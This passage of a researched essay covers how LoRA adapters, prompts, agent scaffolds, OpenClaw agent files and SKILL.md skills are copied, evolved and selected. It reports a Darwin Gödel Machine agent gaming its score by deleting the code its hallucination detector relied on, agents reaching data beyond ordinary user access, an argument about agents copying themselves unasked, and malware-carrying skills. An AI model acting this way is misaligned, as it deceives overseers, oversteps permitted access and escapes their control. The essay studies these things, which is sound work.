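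Kumaresan found a milder effect after moving 16 adapters to two earlier versions of their own base model. The variance in the adapters' scores fell to about 15% of its original value. In 128 tests, the adapters never made the older models noticeably worse. They had no clear effect in 86 tests and helped slightly in 42. An exact copy of an adapter can therefore harm a mismatched model or have little effect on it.

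Such mismatches are easy to make. Aharon and colleagues searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and Mistral 7B version 0.3, and sampled 40 results for each. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 declared a different base from the one in the search, though they may work well on their own base. None of the 40 Mistral results was for version 0.3, and almost all were for the two earlier versions.

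Old adapters can persist for years, because nobody can withdraw an open base model as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, was still the most common base for LoRAs on Civitai. In the summer of 2025, users of another site, LibLib, uploaded 261 new adapters for it in one month.

New work moves to newer base models, however. In the 2026 sample of 63,288 image adapters, 68.7% were for the FLUX family and 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The samples differ too much to measure the decline of Stable Diffusion 1.5 exactly.

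An adapter's maker can bring its character or style to a new base model by training another adapter on the same pictures. Someone who has only the old adapter may have to generate pictures with it and train on those, which risks passing on its mistakes. Either way, only the training data carries over to the new base.

### An experiment with births and deaths

In May 2026, Kumaresan reported an experiment in which adapters did descend from other adapters. Sixteen adapters of rank 8 shared one small language model, whose weights stayed fixed. A small network called a router chose four of them for each text. Gradient descent trained the adapters and the router for 25,000 steps on biology, science, code and general text.

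In some runs, Kumaresan added births and deaths. Every 1,000 steps, the system scored each adapter separately on text held back from training and removed the worst. It blended 20% of the removed adapter's weights into the most similar remaining adapter. It filled the empty place with a mutated copy of one of the fittest adapters 70% of the time, and with a new random adapter otherwise.

Kumaresan measured the results by perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones, so lower is better. With the original router, the average over three runs was 13.3 without births and deaths and 13.7 with them. With a redesigned router, the average was 12.8 without them and 13.1 with them.

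Births and deaths made the result worse in all six matched pairs of runs, by about 2.9% on average. With only three runs per set-up, the statistical evidence is borderline (*p* = 0.047 with the original router and 0.074 with the new one). The complete evolutionary system did about 1.5% better than the original set-up, but this could be chance (*p* = 0.19). The new router accounts for the whole gain. The original router had chosen the same four adapters for every subject and never used the other twelve.

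One likely reason for the poor result is that selection used much less information than gradient descent. Gradient descent calculates how to adjust each number in every active adapter at every step, while selection used a single score per adapter and made about one replacement every 1,000 steps. The scores may also have been too coarse. In the run whose history Kumaresan analysed, 13 of the 22 adapters that died had a score of exactly 0, and the other nine had exactly −1/64.

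New adapters also had little time to catch up. Nine of the 22 were at most about 1,000 steps old when they were removed, so the system was often replacing one new adapter with another.

Kumaresan could not determine which part of the process caused the damage. In an earlier draft, Kumaresan had ruled out the blending of dead adapters into survivors as the cause, but withdrew that claim after finding an error in how the results had been averaged. Without blending, one run was 3.2% worse, another was 1.7% better and the third hardly changed.

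Evolutionary search did beat gradient descent in one test on a much smaller artificial task. Kumaresan trained 16 adapters to specialise in four simple domains, then froze them and reset the router, leaving only the choice of adapters to be learned. Gradient descent closed 0.2% of the gap between a random router and a perfect one. The evolutionary search, which tried 32 random variations of the router at each step and moved towards the better ones, closed 55.9%.

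Gradient descent failed here because it gets no signal about whether adapters that the router leaves out would have done better. Random variation sometimes brings them in. Evolutionary search lost its advantage when the adapters themselves still needed training. It undid some of what partly trained adapters had learned, while further gradient descent improved them.

People searching a public hub choose among adapters that gradient descent has already trained, so selection may help them find a good adapter even if it is a poor way to make one.

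## Prompts and agent scaffolds evolved against benchmarks

Kumaresan's adapters did better under gradient descent alone, but prompts and agent scaffolds consist of text and code, so their makers can't improve them by adjusting numbers slightly. Several research groups instead run an explicit evolutionary loop while the model stays fixed. An ordinary program stores variants, has a language model rewrite one of them, and scores the new version on a benchmark, a set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers.

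### One round of the loop

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) ran such a loop on a coding agent that edits its own scaffold. The name refers to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and then tests it.

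The archive starts with one simple agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share *a* of its test tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*),

and its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to *w*. A childless agent that solves 50% of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. This stops one successful line from taking over the search.

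Next, a separate model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes this change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child. The program tests the child on ten tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and gives only the strongest candidates a longer test. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

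The loop ran for 80 rounds and made one new agent in each. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported faults in real Python projects, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the difference between 38.0% and 30.7% is probably luck. On 50 tasks, an agent with a true score of 31% will typically score about 6.5 points above or below that, so the highest of many scores tends to be too high.

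The archive branches and most agents are not ancestors of the winner, so the 80 rounds produced fewer than 80 generations in the winning line. That line still accumulated changes on SWE-bench. Its agents gained the ability to replace a single passage in a file instead of the whole file, and later to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Two agents in the line scored lower than their parents, and a loop that accepted only improvements would have discarded them.

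### How much the selection contributed

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in the last row had directed variation but almost no selection. A model still proposed changes meant to improve the agent, but the system kept the latest child that could edit code, whatever its score. This version gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. In this experiment, directed changes produced little improvement without a way to compare the results and return to an earlier agent.

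When the first agent made every change, only 32.5% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. Better agents therefore seem to have been better at producing working offspring. Both rates are higher than in Hintze's self-replicating models, where every altered copy of the first genome failed. However, those alterations were random errors, while a model planned the changes here. Some of Hintze's populations survived by ceasing to mutate, but a line in the Darwin Gödel Machine can't, because an outside program requires a new change every round.

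One weakness of the comparison is that a full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, while the versions in the last two rows cost about $10,000 each. The full system's lead on Polyglot is at least larger than the variation between its own runs, three of which averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

The agents could not edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping children. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two less restrictive systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making changes can also be edited. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists as a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, evaluates an agent by all its descendants, since a mediocre agent may have excellent ones.

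### Selecting when the scores are noisy

An agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which repeated runs of one agent on SWE-bench differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, often as much as a single useful edit adds. A loop that keeps a change whenever the score rises will therefore keep some changes that scored higher only by chance.

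Suppose an edit has no effect, so parent and child each solve a task half the time. If each tries the task three times, the child will by chance solve it more often than the parent in 34% of cases. Requiring the child to win again in a fresh comparison with five attempts each lowers this to 13%.

DarwinX, which a team at Salesforce published in August 2026, selects in two stages of this kind. It evolves the scaffold of the company's agent, Monet, while the model stays fixed. The system runs each child scaffold several times on each task and compares its success rates with its parent's. The child passes the first stage if its gains outweigh its losses and the losses alone stay within a limit. For example, a child that rises from one success in three to three in three on one task, and falls from three in three to two in three on another, gains 0.67 and loses 0.33. It passes only if the limit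 is at least 0.33.

A model then reads the evidence and decides whether to promote the child. This stage is lenient so that unusual variants can pass. Before a promoted child can have offspring, the system applies a stricter test, running it more times and rechecking the tasks its ancestors could solve, so that luck doesn't determine the direction of the search. The archive also keeps the variants that fail, in case one has an edit worth combining with another branch.

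On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the evolved scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 75.5% to 83.2%, but DarwinX had used those same tasks for selection. On a second benchmark, TerminalWorld, 41 tasks were held out from selection. The score on the tasks used for selection rose from 50.5% to 100%, while the number of held-out tasks solved rose from 25 to 28, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.45).

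The clearest evidence of a general improvement comes from WebArena-Infinity, where agents operate websites. DarwinX evolved the scaffold on 300 invented tasks, with a language model grading the agent's attempts. On 1,260 separate tasks with fixed checks, the share that the agent solved by permitted means rose from 43.5% to 93.0%.

Repeated testing reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks. An agent may solve the same 94 training tasks every time and still do little better on other tasks.

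### Evolving prompts

DarwinX changes code, tools and prompts together, but earlier loops changed only prompts. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) draws two members of a population at random, scores each on 100 questions, and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. Each new member therefore replaces an existing one, which is full competition in Godfrey-Smith's sense. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents compete only for the chance to become parents, because its archive can keep growing.

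Each member of the population also contains a mutation prompt, which instructs the model how to rewrite the other prompts, and these mutation prompts evolve too. The best result on a set of school mathematics problems was 83.9%, achieved with the one-word prompt "SOLUTION". A rival method had reached 80.2% with a prompt instructing the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. Few people would have predicted that ranking, so a loop has an advantage if it tests prompts instead of relying on guesses about which will work.

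Promptbreeder's loop used only the score from each test. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) added an explanation of the failures. Its system runs a prompt on a few examples and gives a model the full record, including the reasoning, tool outputs and any error messages. The model works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same examples, the system adds it to the pool and scores it on a larger set.

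GEPA chooses parents from the prompts that score best on at least one example. Suppose prompt A solves examples 1 and 2, prompt B solves only example 3, and prompt C solves only example 1. GEPA drops C because A solves everything C does. It then picks A two thirds of the time and B one third, so later prompts can still build on whatever lets B solve example 3. On four sets of tasks, this rule raised scores by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the highest scorer.

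One prompt, used for questions that need facts from several documents, began as a single line asking for a search query. The evolved version explains that the second search should look for what the first one missed. It gives an example in which the first document has the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the second search should be for the region, such as the Madeira archipelago. Every later copy inherited this lesson from practice as part of its text.

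Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, which changes a model's weights in response to scores. They used reinforcement learning to train an adapter for Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, with 24,000 trial runs per task. The adapter gained an average of 3.7 points over six sets of tasks. GEPA gained 9.6 points with an average of about 3,900 runs, though the adapter did better on competition mathematics. Kumaresan's selection used only one coarse score per adapter, while GEPA used written feedback and a model that could interpret it.

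Recombination has had mixed results in these systems. Merging lines of prompts raised GEPA's average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points on GPT-4.1 Mini, but cut it from 9.6 to 7.2 on Qwen3 8B. In DarwinX, a merged scaffold solved 28 of the 41 TerminalWorld tasks, one more than the best of four specialists. The system rejected every merge on WebArena-Infinity.

### Evolving programs

The same kind of loop can evolve a program that solves one problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, keeps a population of programs and has language models rewrite the better ones. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the programs were mostly search methods. Each got a fixed amount of time to look for a mathematical object with a desired property, and its score depended on the best object it found. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026)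 uses the system to speed up encryption software, and only correct programs with high scores return to the population.

AlphaEvolve's final scores don't show how a population reached them. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded 121 runs of four related systems, including GEPA, on mathematics and competitive programming problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together they produced 10,672 different programs.

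The median winning program was only six steps from the starting program in mathematics and four in competitive programming. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. A few large, planned changes can achieve a lot, but this process is very different from the slow build-up of many small changes.

Much of the variation was also repetitive. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the search. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score. Edits intended to improve a program can thus repeat the same few ideas, much as a mutation can restore a gene to an earlier form.

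### A model of directed evolution

In GEPA, a child inherits what its parent learned during testing, so the inheritance is Lamarckian. DarwinX goes further by adding what worked and what failed after each test to a memory that all its branches share, so a line can benefit from the mistakes of another line that left no descendants.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao calculated how much faster such inheritance could make a population adapt. In their model, each individual chooses one of two actions. In each generation, one action succeeds for everyone, and only those who chose it have offspring. If the first action succeeds with probability *p*, a line grows fastest when a fraction *p* of its members choose it. A line that always makes the same choice dies out when that choice fails.

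If a fraction *f* choose the first action instead, the line's average growth, measured as the logarithm of its size, is lower by

*p* ln(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

per generation. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret. It is zero when *f* equals *p*, and near that point it rises with the square of the distance.

In the main example, *p* changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new environment, while the rest still behave in a way that suits the old one. The adaptation time is the number of generations until the population's regret falls to a chosen fraction of its starting value, such as 1%. Because regret is proportional to the square of the gap in behaviour, a fall to 1% means closing 90% of that gap.

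Under what Lo and Zhao call Darwinian evolution, neither line changes its behaviour, so the rare line has to grow to about 90% of the population. Its initial advantage is 0.081 per generation. At that rate, raising its odds from 1:9,999 to 9:1 takes ln(89,991)/0.081, or about 141 generations, close to the 145 in their simulations.

Under Lamarckian evolution, the common line also learns. Each generation, it closes 10% of its remaining gap and passes on the change. Since 0.9<sup>22</sup> is about 0.1, it closes about 90% of the original gap in 22 generations, however rare the other line is.

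Under agent-directed evolution, the common line also produces variants of itself before it learns. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half, and an evaluator picks the best. With one variant per generation, the adaptation time falls to 6.2 generations, and with ten it falls to 3.9. More generally, Lo and Zhao prove that for a strict enough target, the agent-directed process is the fastest and the Darwinian process the slowest, provided that learning closes more than a certain share of the gap each generation (7.8% in the example).

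The ranking depends heavily on the assumptions. The Darwinian population has no mutation, so it can only spread a behaviour that already exists. In the other two cases, every change is in the right direction. Changes to real scaffolds are less reliable. Nearly half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents could no longer edit code, and changes without selection by score achieved almost nothing. Lo and Zhao also compare adaptation times in generations, not hours or dollars.

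Natural selection operates in all three versions of the model. In the Price equation, the Darwinian version has only the effect of unequal copying, while the other two also have an average improvement from parent to offspring. The agent in the third version can also decide how many variants to make, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine people fixed the number of parents per round at two or four.

### Fidelity and turnover

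Inside an evolutionary loop, the program can copy a prompt or scaffold exactly, but once the host model changes, it is harder to predict how closely the copy's effect will match the original's.

The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench worked even better with a newer model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. With o3-mini, the success rate rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini lost nearly all its advantage with Claude models, beating the first agent by little more than one percentage point. Zhang, Hu and colleagues present both results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the second supports this only weakly.

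Prompts kept more of their effect when moved between models in GEPA's test. Prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. An adapter for Qwen3 8B would not have worked on GPT-4.1 Mini.

Prompts and scaffolds turn over faster than whole models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced a new agent every four hours, at roughly $275 each. Copying the code takes almost none of that time, and most of GEPA's trial runs go into scoring candidates, so testing rather than copying limits the pace of evolution. Noisy scores slow it further, because running each task five times takes five times as much computing as running it once.

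These populations have variation, inheritance and large differences in reproductive success, and some of their lines accumulate improvements. But an outside program selects each parent, triggers each change and stores each child. If somebody stops the program, reproduction stops, and even a high-scoring scaffold has no further offspring unless people copy it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not use their evolved agents on real projects.

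People also decide what counts as success, which is one reason to see these loops as breeding. Defining the score can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA with the score reversed, so that it searched for instructions that made a model fail at competition mathematics while still describing the task correctly. The winning prompt mentioned that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. It lowered GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

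### Scoring well without solving the problem

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found a clear case of a loop exploiting its score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result as ordinary text instead of using a tool. To remove this habit, the researchers ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 rounds with a different score. The scaffold added special markers to its log whenever the agent used a tool. The agent lost points if the markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating the log.

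One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes to its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent scored 1.67 honestly, partly by deleting invented tool use from the output, so selection by score alone would favor the agent that cheated.

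Zhang, Hu and colleagues hid the detection code from the agents during self-modification, and report that such exploits were more common when the agents could see it. This is a drawback of directed variation, because a model that can read the test can design a change just to pass it.

Lo and Zhao cite this case and extend their model to cover it. If the evaluator selects for the wrong behaviour, more variants only bring the line to that behaviour sooner. The population can still recover, because real reproductive success favours the rare line that behaves correctly, but a small error takes a long time to correct. If the evaluator selects for 0.55 when the best value is 0.6, the correct line has a lasting advantage of only about 0.005 per generation and would need about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. A benchmark loop usually has no second test like reproductive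 success, so people have to look beyond the score to correct the error.

A program can also overfit the visible tests without using any trick. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on the hidden tests that a programming contest had used for its final ranking. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system that had appeared to improve lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while another system gained 1,606.

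Selection doesn't always favour cheating. On WebArena-Infinity, Monet could write code that controlled the browser, and before evolution it often used that code to reach data that an ordinary user couldn't see or to change records directly. Zhang, Dai and colleagues audited nearly all its runs and found 293 that broke the rules before evolution and 17 after. The evolved scaffold includes instructions for the agent to work out what a finished task should look like, use the website's own functions and check that the change was saved. The researchers caution that new safeguards in the software may also have contributed to the fall.

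## Agents defined by text files, and the skills they share

The researchers left the Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffolds in an archive and did not use them on real projects. By contrast, people do use OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI agents, which they run on their own computers and talk to through apps such as WhatsApp and Discord. OpenClaw took its present name in late January 2026, and by 3 March it had more stars (users' bookmarks) than any other software project on GitHub, according to *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies agent frameworks. Cochran (2026), in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, calls it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history.

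### What makes one agent different from another

OpenClaw agents all run the same program and differ mainly in a folder of plain text files. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by Bau Lab, a Northeastern University research group that runs several of these agents, describes the main files. SOUL.md sets out the agent's personality, values and style. AGENTS.md contains working rules, such as when to stay quiet in a group chat. MEMORY.md stores what the agent has learned and should keep between sessions. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) sorts an agent's files into identity, knowledge and capability (its skills).

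Users supply the model, either by renting one from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google or by running one themselves. The framework adds the text of the files to the model's input at every turn, according to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), and by default it cuts off any file after 20,000 characters.

Agents can edit these files as they work. Bau Lab describes a new agent as generic, but says that after a week it has an email account, a browser and opinions about AI identity. Such edits change one agent without adding another to the population. But if someone copies the folder, the new agent starts with what the old one has learned, so the inheritance is Lamarckian, as it was for GEPA's prompts.

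Edits can also take an agent away from its original job. *SemaClaw* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer whose SOUL.md has drifted towards that of a general assistant. Other software may keep sending it code to review because it is still named "code-reviewer". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which thirteen OpenClaw agents were not allowed to change their own SOUL.md, to prevent this sort of drift.

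### Copying an agent without its model

The files that distinguish one agent from another take up about 50 kilobytes. A model with 500 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, or 20 million times as much. Even if an agent's notes and logs bring its files to a megabyte, they are still only a millionth the size of the model's weights. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, sending a megabyte takes less than a second, while sending a terabyte takes more than nine days.

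In March 2026, one AI safety writer made an argument that starts from this difference. The writer uses the term "personality self-replicator" for an agent that copies its own files to another computer and starts them running there. The agent only has to copy those files, because the framework is free to download and the model is for rent. If a user asks her agent to set up a copy of itself on a server, she gets a second agent with the same character and aims, and no harm is done. The writer worries about agents that do this when nobody has asked them to and nobody is watching.

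If such copying became common, the other conditions for natural selection would probably hold too. The agents' files change as they work, copies would inherit the changes, and some versions would leave more copies than others. The population could then become more inclined to spread and better at it, within the limits of the available models. Text files also usually still work after being edited, and an agent can take passages from an unrelated agent's files, so lines of descent would not stay separate as species do.

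Computer viruses copy themselves easily but can't adapt to unfamiliar situations. Memes and the seed prompts of the spiral personas need people to pass them on. A capable model can solve new problems, but its weights are hard to copy because they are large and companies guard them. An agent made of text files would be as easy to copy as a virus and could use a rented model to solve problems and rewrite itself.

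The argument's author does not expect such agents to threaten civilisation and compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which cost money, waste time and erode trust. The author considers a model that escaped with its own weights much more serious, because a model able to do that would be dangerous in other ways. The author also concedes that these agents may be easy to shut down, and notes that nobody had yet measured well how reliable they are on long tasks. Their dependence on a rented model is another weakness, because its owner can refuse to serve them and the same files may produce a rather different agent on another company's model.

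The idea is older than OpenClaw. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, measures abilities an AI agent would need to copy itself. It mostly covers models that copy their own weights, but it includes an "API only" case, in which the copy keeps using a model over the internet. Because RepliBench tests weight copying separately from the other abilities, its results also help in judging agents that don't copy weights.

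Natural selection among self-copying OpenClaw agents is still a prediction, because there seems to be no documented case, as of early December 2026, of such agents spreading without supervision. In October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) still treated self-replicating AI as something to come. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments, but on models that carry their weights. Flux, an agent that Bau Lab lists, began in a conversation with another agent, Ash, without the usual human setup. But Flux makes generative art and Ash manages a chat server, so this looks more like one agent helping to set up another than like copying.

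### Files, persona or whole system

Readers of the argument disagreed about what would be replicating. One wanted a name other than "personality", which suggests only a character, because an OpenClaw agent is a whole system of code, memory, prompts and persona. A character usually depends on both a prompt and a particular model. This reader thought weights, characters, single conversations and whole systems could each replicate, with different fidelity and by different routes.

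The author replied that the name was meant to highlight what doesn't need copying. Anyone can download the framework and the model stays where it is, so only a few identity files have to move. Another reader wanted to separate the effects of the prompt on a character from those of training. Claude has a fairly narrow range of characters whatever the prompt. An agent that rents its model can rewrite its own files but probably can't do much to retrain the model.

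Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of fidelity. The effect depends on the whole system, but only the files form lines of descent. If two agents have different SOUL.md files, their copies will differ in the same way. An improvement to the framework, by contrast, reaches every agent whose owner installs it, related or not. For example, Ben Welsh's agent Kip reports in *The Clawtributor* (2026) that OpenClaw had accepted the agent's first repair, which stopped long names on a settings page from running into the next column. Every OpenClaw user can now have the repair, so it gives copies of Kip no advantage over other agents.

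### How much people copy skills

People already copy the skills that such agents use on a large scale. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. Each skill has a file called SKILL.md, with a name and a short description at the top and the instructions below. An agent normally sees only the descriptions at first, and loads the rest of a skill when its description seems to fit the task. An agent may therefore never load a skill with a vague description, however good the instructions are.

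By July 2026, *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) had collected 3.8 million SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories. Of these, 50.5% were byte-for-byte copies of another file in the collection. That is far more copying than Zarzycki found in repository rule files. One likely reason is that people write a rule file for one project but a skill for a kind of task that many projects share.

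Searching only for exact matches misses edited copies. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills from a different source, the marketplace SkillsMP. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% closely resembled at least one other skill. Of the pairs with the same or similar names, 97% differed somewhere. One person copied a 17,056-character skill for making animated GIFs and added only a single line, which assigned it to a category. Another added about 2,700 characters to a spreadsheet skill and left the original 10,600 unchanged.

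As with prompts, resemblance does not prove descent, and some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk. Excluding the ten most productive accounts lowers the share of skills with a close relative from 66.8% to 56.1%, so mass republishing explains only part of the resemblance.

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, followed skills from the registry skills.sh into ordinary software projects. They matched 2,462 skills in those projects to a published source, and about three quarters were nearly identical to it when adopted. Just over half received no changes afterwards. They matched skills by name, so they would have missed renamed copies.

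Adopters who changed a skill mostly fitted it to their own project. One replaced a software library named in an Android skill with the one the project used. Some also removed the licence and the author's name, which makes the skill's descent harder to trace. Later changes were mostly additions, as they are in rule files. *From Anatomy to Smells* (2026) found that defects in SKILL.md files become more common as skills evolve.

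Tool configurations are harder to pass on. A configuration records which programs and services an agent may use and how to reach them. Much of that applies to only one machine or account, so an exact copy may be useless on another computer. OpenClaw keeps notes of this kind in a file called TOOLS.md. Even skills often depend on tools that the new host lacks. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) reports that many skills in folders meant for other agents name tools that only Claude Code provides. An agent without those tools may be unable to follow even a perfect copy of the skill.

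### Who copied from whom

Seddik also used the dated histories of GitHub repositories to reconstruct how skills spread. The data cover 2.19 million adoptions, each a case of a repository acquiring a skill. If someone added at least ten skill files at once, and one earlier repository already had at least half of those that existed elsewhere, Seddik treated that repository as their source.

One skill, web-design-guidelines, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copies. This is the best evidence so far that artifacts around a model form long lines of descent in public. The data span ten months, so a generation of this skill took at most about 25 days on average, close to the pace of the deepest families of open-weight models.

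The exact parents are less certain. In 1,534 folders, installation software had recorded where a skill came from. The recorded source nearly always had the skill first, but Seddik's method identified it in only 26.7% of cases. The method tends to select a large catalogue that held many of the same skills. It also can't identify the source when someone copies a single skill.

Most adoptions led to no further copies, and a few repositories supplied almost all the copies that were made. Seddik measures this unevenness with a number, *k*, that epidemiologists use for outbreaks in which a few people infect most of the others. If each adoption leads to *R* further copies on average, the share that lead to none is (1 + *R*/*k*)<sup>−*k*</sup>. Seddik estimates *k* at 0.086. If *R* were 1, about 80% of adoptions would lead to no further copies, compared with 37% if every adoption had the same chance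 of being copied.

People mostly copied skills in bundles or whole catalogues. In Seddik's model of how they chose a source for a bundle, a repository that others had copied twice as often was about three times as likely to be the next source, other things being equal (2<sup>1.64</sup> ≈ 3.1). The popularity of individual skills had a weaker effect.

A mediocre skill can therefore spread widely because it is in a popular catalogue. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, *S* is low, meaning that success depends little on intrinsic traits.

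People seldom update a skill once they have copied it. Only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit to their source, whereas between 47% and 84% of copied files of ordinary code receive security fixes from the original. Gao and colleagues also found that when both a copy and its source had changed, 62.3% of the copies had changed independently. This independence is bad for security, but it preserves the differences between lineages that selection requires.

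Seddik's data include one possible sign of selection between versions. Modified copies gained the ability to run commands on the user's computer more often than they lost it. This trend came from owners who replaced their version with a different one, since owners' own edits added and removed the ability about equally often. It is unclear whether the owners who switched wanted the ability or just took the newest version.

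### Downloads and malicious skills

A public registry could make selection stronger by showing users which skills work. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's registry, ClawHub, grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days between March and June 2026. The most popular tenth of skills received 46.9% of downloads, and the least popular half received 18.8%. Downloads are less concentrated on ClawHub than on Hugging Face.

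Of the skills listed on the site in June, 97.5% were still there in July. Xiong and Zhang found that none of the measures they tested (downloads, stars, number of versions and number of files) consistently predicted which skills would remain. More than three quarters of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, so users had little besides the download count and the description to judge them by. As with adapters, a new skill doesn't have to displace an old one.

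Zhu and colleagues found that inferior variants persist too, at least by their measure. In families of three or more similarly named skills, 67% of the skills had a more complete relative, meaning one with at least as much length, code and explanation, and more of at least one of them. Length is a doubtful sign of quality, though, as the overgrown prompts in Chakrabarti's experiment showed.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. In February 2026, Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, or about 12%. *ASTELD* reports that the total later rose to 1,184. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (Hu, Shang and Zhang, 2026) found that over 30% of 26,502 skills were labeled suspicious or malicious in March. But many of the publishers with the most flagged skills were companies with no ill intent, whose skills did inherently risky things such as running code.

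By June the registry was more than 20 times as large as Koi Security's sample. One of its scanners, VirusTotal, had labelled 4,643 skills suspicious and only 210 malicious (about 0.3% of the listings). That percentage may be too low, because when Xiong and Zhang had people review a sample, VirusTotal had flagged only about a quarter of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look.

Harmful additions don't seem to spread as well as the skills that carry them. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that 22 skills installed the same malware. Most of these skills' close relatives had the same legitimate instructions without the malware, and it persisted across only three of the links between relatives. Seddik found that skills with risky features, such as bundled programs or instructions for risky actions, reached fewer repositories than expected by chance. Users may avoid such skills, or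 the skills may suit fewer projects.

### Whether forks diverge

On GitHub, a fork is a copy of a whole repository under another account. OpenClaw had 29,600 forks within weeks, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), and about 51,000 in March. The population therefore seems large, but forks that nobody has changed add no variation to it.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many OpenClaw forks differ from the original. The closest evidence is in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which examined 67,264 forks of six popular skill collections. About 90% had no changes after their first five minutes. Among the rest, Wu and colleagues found 1,126 separate sets of edits to existing skills, so fewer than 2% of all the forks had adapted a skill. Others may have added new skills,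 which Wu and colleagues did not count.

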